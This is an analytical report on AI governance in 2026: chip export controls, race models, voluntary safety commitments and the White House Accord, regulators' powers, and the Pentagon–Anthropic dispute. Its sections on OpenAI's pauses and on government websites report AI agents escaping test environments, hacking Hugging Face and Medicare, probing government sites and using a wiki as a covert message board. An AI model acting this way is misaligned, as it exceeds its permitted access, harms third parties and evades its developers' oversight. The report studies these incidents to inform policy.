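The controls have not stopped China from building strong models. They may have delayed it, but that is harder to establish because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted.

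There is good evidence that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Companies have sought licences for 3.4 million chips for Chinese customers, which they would not have done if those customers already had enough. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

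The lag between Chinese and American models is weaker evidence. Suppose a Chinese developer has a seventh of its American rival's compute but knows the same methods. It can match the rival's current model once better methods have cut the compute required sevenfold. That takes about 1.8 years (log 7 / log 3) if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about ten months if it falls tenfold a year.

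The observed lags are shorter. Raschka estimated a lag of three months for the best open model, and a group of US senators cited estimates of six to nine months for Chinese AI in general. Distillation and smuggling could explain the difference, as could Chinese developers concentrating their chips on fewer projects or American laboratories holding back their best models. Methods may also be improving faster than tenfold a year. At Epoch's upper estimate of fiftyfold, the expected lag would be only six months. A short lag could therefore occur whether the controls work fairly well or leak badly.

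A country with few chips may produce an excellent model but be unable to run millions of copies of it for businesses, researchers or an army. Long waiting times, high prices or strict usage limits at Chinese AI companies would suggest that chip controls were restricting the use of AI in China, even while its best models scored well.

The February 2027 deadline for data centres is a clearer test than most of whether rented chips matter to Chinese developers. If they do, the developers should train fewer or smaller models, and the lag should grow as models trained after the deadline come out. If nothing changes, either the developers had other sources of chips or the data centres found ways to continue. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and use foreign data centres mainly to serve customers, so it would also help to know where they train their models.

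In the long run, the most important figure is Chinese chip production. Controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips even when Nvidia's are better, and that revenue helps Huawei improve. But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022, so growth in production alone would not show that the controls had backfired. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s that Washington had approved suggests it is willing to accept slower progress for now to get suppliers that the United States cannot cut off.

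## Do company safety promises hold, and can regulators check them?

Chip controls affect who can build powerful AI, but they do not make developers careful. Governments have mostly relied on developers' own promises for that. A company may make a promise sincerely and then find that keeping it helps a less careful rival.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

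A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same caution, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its caution by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting caution when the gain equals the cost:

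s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, where the largest possible gap in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
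| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. (More teams can lower it when each knows only its own capability and μ is large, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.)

The risk is also lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's caution, s, depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own caution to s − Δ, and its expected payoff would also be s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be no more cautious than this without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a margin of 0.1 and e = 1, the leader's caution is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

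This seems to be an argument against making developers reveal what their models can do, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and they risk a shared disaster whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. In between, either pattern can last. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

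The two models give different results because the teams in the 2013 model choose their level of caution once and cannot react. Real developers can react, so the newer model is the better guide on this point, and its results favour disclosure.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) assigns points to the outcomes of a similar game. A careful company with a careful rival earns 59 points. It could earn 121.6 by cutting corners if it avoided a disaster, so cutting corners has the higher expected score unless the chance of disaster is above about 51 per cent. If the rival is already cutting corners, a careful company earns only 5.4 points but could earn 68 by doing the same. Caution then has the higher expected score only if the chance of disaster is above 92 per cent.

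Between those two thresholds, each company does best by copying the other, so a believable promise can persuade both to be careful, even without penalties. Below the lower threshold, such a promise does little because each company gains by cheating whatever the other does.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company could reduce the risk of catastrophe by acting alone. In its starting scenario, three companies each spend half their compute on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one company almost stops this work, the other two cut their share only to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule makes all three almost stop, the risk falls to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent figure comes from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures.

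### How earlier promises fared

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including outside testing and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score means that outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke it, since a company may guard its weights well without disclosing it.

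Some companies have since revised their promises to account for competition. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped a pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. The race model would predict both changes, which are also more honest than promises a company expects to break.

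### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
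- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, and to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies agreed no date for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet every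 deadline before any auditing takes place.

The accord has no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned consequences for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he praised the companies' self-policing. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. American regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as consumer deception, but a promise to have "controls" is so vague that deception would be hard to prove.

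The accord also doesn't regulate how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects them to keep racing as they do now, although audits might lead them to spend more on safety. Even if each company devoted a quarter of its compute to safety, the risk in Gan's model would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord "a start". The audits could at least produce evidence that does not exist now, if the auditors get enough access and someone outside the companies sees their findings.

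### OpenAI's two pauses

The accord followed a run of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack forced the company to pause training. The same day, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to slow AI development.

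OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

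Anthropic did not join the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days earlier Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made slowing down unnecessary.

The second pause began after an agent in training got onto the public internet on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, and then all training and testing of its most capable models, until it had fixed the gap and tested the fix. It resumed on 1 October with stricter controls, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes.

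These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race model, because OpenAI stopped twice while its closest rival carried on. But both pauses were short, and both followed an incident that the company had failed to prevent. Görgen summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. Managers told them that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Armstrong and colleagues describe this trade-off between speed and caution. OpenAI also decided by itself when it was safe to start again.

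### Who noticed the agents on government websites

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had collected public information from the Census Bureau and from two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. OpenAI found no sign that they had used official credentials, reached private data or changed anything.

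Transluce, an independent research laboratory, also reported a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. The department said its own checks had found no effect on its site. Transluce's full report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), adds a failed attempt on Canada's national archives and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states. Transluce found no case in which agents got information that was not already public, and it could not trace all of the activity to OpenAI.

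Accounts differ on who noticed the activity first. OpenAI said it found the activity during a continuing review of its models' behaviour. Transluce said it came across new details in public data and took them to OpenAI, and Görgen writes that OpenAI had missed the intrusions. No public account credits the agencies with the discovery. Transluce could see the activity because the agents sent requests through public web services that keep records. If the agents had left no public trail, outsiders would probably have had to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

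OpenAI has sometimes been slow to disclose incidents. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company kept quiet for weeks after its agents used the wiki as a message board. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then cited six independent investigations that found more than ten other sites the company had not disclosed. Görgen describes a more serious delay after an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

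Other companies besides OpenAI have had such incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has reported one. These counts cannot show which company is safest, because a company that investigates and publishes its incidents will look worse than one that does neither.

### METR's review of Anthropic

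An outside reviewer can learn much more if a company cooperates. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but mostly for a different reason, giving more weight to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. This makes the conclusion temporary, because the models keep improving. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

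METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and those examples lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring. Readers of the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view. The review is good evidence that private access improves oversight, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing it. But METR could only publish its criticism, not make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic could refuse it access next time.

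### When a joint slowdown breaks the law

If one company's restraint achieves little, AI companies could agree to slow down together, but they would risk breaking American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule an agreement between competitors to limit output illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

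On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, since companies may legally reach the same opinion separately. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown.

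Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right about different kinds of cooperation. Gan notes that courts weigh the benefits and harms of joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning them outright. Companies can therefore share a test for dangerous cyber skills with fairly little legal risk. An agreement not to train larger models for six months would be much harder to defend. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the competition experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to publish guidance.

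Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a standards body, with a launch planned by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. OpenAI has said it will pursue industry standards "with or without government support", and that international standards should determine when development slows or stops. If the companies agreed on such limits privately, they could look like a cartel and could use the same rules to keep out smaller rivals.

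A legal limit would remove most of the competition-law problem, because a company that obeys it is not conspiring with its competitors. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a law. Competition law therefore makes self-regulation weakest at limiting speed, where the race models suggest companies most need a common rule.

### What public regulators can do

A regulator needs the power to see what a developer is doing, compel it to change, and punish it if it refuses. The table compares the main bodies and laws on these three powers.

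| Body or law | See | Compel | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents and evaluate models | Require fixes, or restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Fine up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| British and American testing institutes | Test models that developers agree to share | No power | No power |
| California | Receive incident reports and risk summaries | Require publication and reporting | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
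| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Receive incident reports | Require publication and reporting | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Bills before Congress | Evaluate models through a new regulator | Block dangerous models | Depends on the bill |

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers now in force. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. If the developer's documents are not enough, the office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

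A 3 per cent fine on a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. The office could impose such fines only from 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to use them.

In 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone most rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to December 2027, but kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models. The amendments also gave the office more authority over products that a company builds on its own model. That makes it easier to investigate a chatbot and its underlying model together, but gives the office more work. In 2025, the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, and many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy instead of enforcement.

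A regulator may have legal access to an AI system without being able to understand it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. The regulator may then have to rely on the developer's explanation of its own tests, like the health ministry facing the governor's dilemma.

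The Act has nevertheless changed what companies write down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its practices for models the Act covers, alongside its existing voluntary framework. A code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, whereas OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare incident.

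The Act's main weakness here is that its duties centre on models that a company puts on the European market, whereas most of the 2026 incidents happened while OpenAI was training or testing. The code also calls for developers to manage risks during development, but the office will find it harder to act against a model that no customer has used.

### The British and American testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI have more technical experience than most regulators. Developers often let them test models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed so that testers can see what the model can do without them. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

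Developers have good reason to share a model when they want free expert help, but less reason when they expect the result to delay a release, and neither institute can require them to share it. Testing before release would also have missed OpenAI's 2026 incidents, because the agents escaped during training and internal tests. To catch such incidents, an institute would need access to a company's monitoring records while the company was still building the model.

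### California and New York

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers some of this internal activity. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish a safety framework and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. That protection could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where the public learned from a newspaper that warnings had been ignored.

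Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their own developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that probed a government website and got only public data would probably not count.

The fine is also small. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 equals $1 million every ten and a half minutes. A public lawsuit might worry the company more than the fine. New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state can order a developer to hold back a model because it is dangerous. The US Justice Department also has a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

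### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ in how they would use these powers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have less to measure a company against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they might have seen the 2026 incidents as they happened. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders.

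The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which is close to the common rule in Gan's model. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and only one Republican supports it. None of the three is law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

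### How strong the case for self-regulation is

The best argument for self-regulation is speed. OpenAI stopped training within days of finding a problem and rewrote its monitoring within weeks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a frontier developer under it until August 2026. In the meantime, the Act's drafters had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first version barely mentioned.

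The other argument for involving companies is their expertise, which is why Bremmer and Suleyman wanted them to help make the rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for example, proposes requiring developers to document the evidence for safety before they continue a major training run. The idea came partly from OpenAI's own failures, and a regulator could adopt it.

But developers also have a stake in the rules. Arun (2025), in *The Silicon Valley Effect*, argues that the largest AI companies shape law and public debate to protect their business. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, gave $25 million with his wife to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation gives the public a reason to want an overseer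 that the companies did not help choose, even if it did not influence the accord. In a September poll cited by the newspaper, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Self-regulation has worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Its ratings affected what operators paid for insurance, and a federal regulator could shut a plant down if peer pressure failed. Most operators were also local monopolies, so being careful did not lose them customers to competitors. AI companies share the fear of a disaster that would discredit everyone, but they compete fiercely and have no comparable federal regulator.

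The record of 2026 suggests that companies are good at fixing problems they have acknowledged but much less reliable at finding and reporting them. Governments could address that weakness without writing detailed technical rules. They could require developers to send the accord's audit reports to a public regulator, let the regulator question the auditors, and punish companies that hide incidents. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States, so lying in an audit report would carry more legal risk if the report went to a federal regulator and not only to the company's board.

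## Who decides how a state's armed forces use AI?

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two of the limits on its AI models. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration tried to cut the company out of federal work. The dispute directly tested whether a state or its supplier sets the limits on military AI.

### From contract to removal order

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations. The two uses it excluded were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

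In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

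On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

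On 2 March, Michael wrote the memo calling Anthropic a hostile party. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws the next day. On 4 March, however, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Within days of the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

### Why the two court rulings can coexist

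The law firm Jones Walker explains that Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law of 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
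| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the 2011 law covers covert acts such as hacking, so a company that openly insists on contract terms does not count as an adversary under it. She also found no good reason to expect sabotage. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

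The 2018 law has a broader definition. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow, readings that made Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant.

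The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under the 2018 law, so a designation under one law can be unlawful while the designation under the other stands.

The courts disagreed about free speech. Lin relied on Michael's memo, in which he complained about Anthropic's hostility "through the press". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that Hegseth acted only after it refused the contract term. The timing cannot settle whether he acted over the refusal or the publicity, because Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement. Michael's memo cites both the contract terms and the publicity.

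Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law applied only to deliberate, deceptive subversion, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. At the hearing in May, she had called Anthropic's designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Courthouse News.

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Civilian agencies can therefore use Claude, and military contractors can use it in their other business. But the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it.

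On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

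### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, so a company that decides which lawful operations may use its product is making military policy without answering to the public. The Pentagon also has a practical argument, since an officer facing incoming missiles could not wait for a company to approve an exception. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

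That objection is strong against restrictions that could stop a model in the middle of an operation. It is weaker against a limit the Pentagon knows about in advance, because the Pentagon can plan around the limit or buy another product. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that nobody can fully predict what a model's training will make it refuse. At the hearing, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this unpredictability also supports Anthropic's view that Claude is not ready to choose whom to kill.

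Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and may refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. It also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people but have enough analysts to study only a few hundred. With AI, it could profile everyone in the records under the same law.

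Anthropic didn't have much of a veto either. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and its usage policy was a contractual limit that it had no technical means to enforce. It could set a rule, which is one of the four tasks of oversight, but it had to trust the Pentagon to follow that rule.

Both arguments can be right. An elected government should decide what its armed forces do, and a company should be free not to help. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

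The remaining dispute is over how far the government can go beyond ending the contract. It had some reason to go further, because contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that ending all such uses would be quicker than examining each one. But this does not justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. Government lawyers conceded that the attempt had no legal basis.

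### When another supplier will say yes

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under its contract, the Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so this limit is weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI kept control over its models' safeguards and later added a term against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", though as a competitor he had reason to be critical.

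Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April.

One company's refusal has little effect when others can take its place. Suppose the Pentagon has four possible suppliers, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing. The Pentagon is left without a supplier only if all four refuse, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. With one supplier, the probability would be 50 per cent.

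In practice the decisions are not independent, because suppliers can see what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the California court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company willing to give up a contract on principle might not risk that much revenue. Suppliers could refuse together, but competitors who agree to do so could face a competition lawsuit.

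A company's refusal has more effect when the alternatives are worse or take time to install. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and allowed six months for the transition away from it. In April, weeks after the designation, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. A company with the best model has some bargaining power, as Musk had with Starlink in Ukraine, but only until its competitors catch up. If an open-weight model is good enough, the Pentagon can run and modify it without any supplier's permission.

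### The Pentagon's own rules on autonomy

Once suppliers accept any lawful use, the limits have to come from the law and the Pentagon. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in 2023), requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

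A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. The weapons must also pass realistic tests. These rules could stop a badly designed weapon, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive.

The directive also covers only weapons, so an AI model that just recommends targets to an officer would generally not need the senior review, even if the officer approved nearly everything it suggested.

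### Congress, inspectors and courts

Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law. They would then apply to every supplier and to models the Pentagon runs itself, and "any lawful use" would no longer include the banned uses. This would also answer the democratic objection, because elected representatives would have set the limits. Congress has already required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, but the Pentagon can still make those changes.

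Reporting duties also depend on someone enforcing them. Under the 2011 law, Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic. Lin found that he sent six identical letters that did not discuss such measures, and that Congress did not ask for more information.

The Pentagon's internal checks also failed. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who was not involved in the negotiations, but Michael wrote it while he was still bargaining with Anthropic.

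The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programmes that no supplier or journalist can see. But the defense secretary can block some investigations on national security grounds, and Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025. That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office that oversees realistic weapons testing. The Pentagon therefore has fewer independent experts to check whether its AI works, while it asks suppliers to leave that judgement to it.

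Courts have a narrower role. Both Anthropic cases were about how the government treated a supplier, and neither required a judge to decide whether a particular military use of AI was lawful. Someone who suspects AI surveillance may also be unable to prove it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

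Judges are also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

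### Allies and employees

Allies can refuse to provide bases or intelligence for operations they object to. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. The United States had to change its plans, but it invaded from Kuwait anyway. An ally could demand limits on AI targeting in exchange for its help, but it would need to know how American forces were using AI and be willing to risk losing American protection.

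Employees have had some success in influencing their own companies. After thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let its contract expire, but other contractors continued the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers were competing for the same military business.

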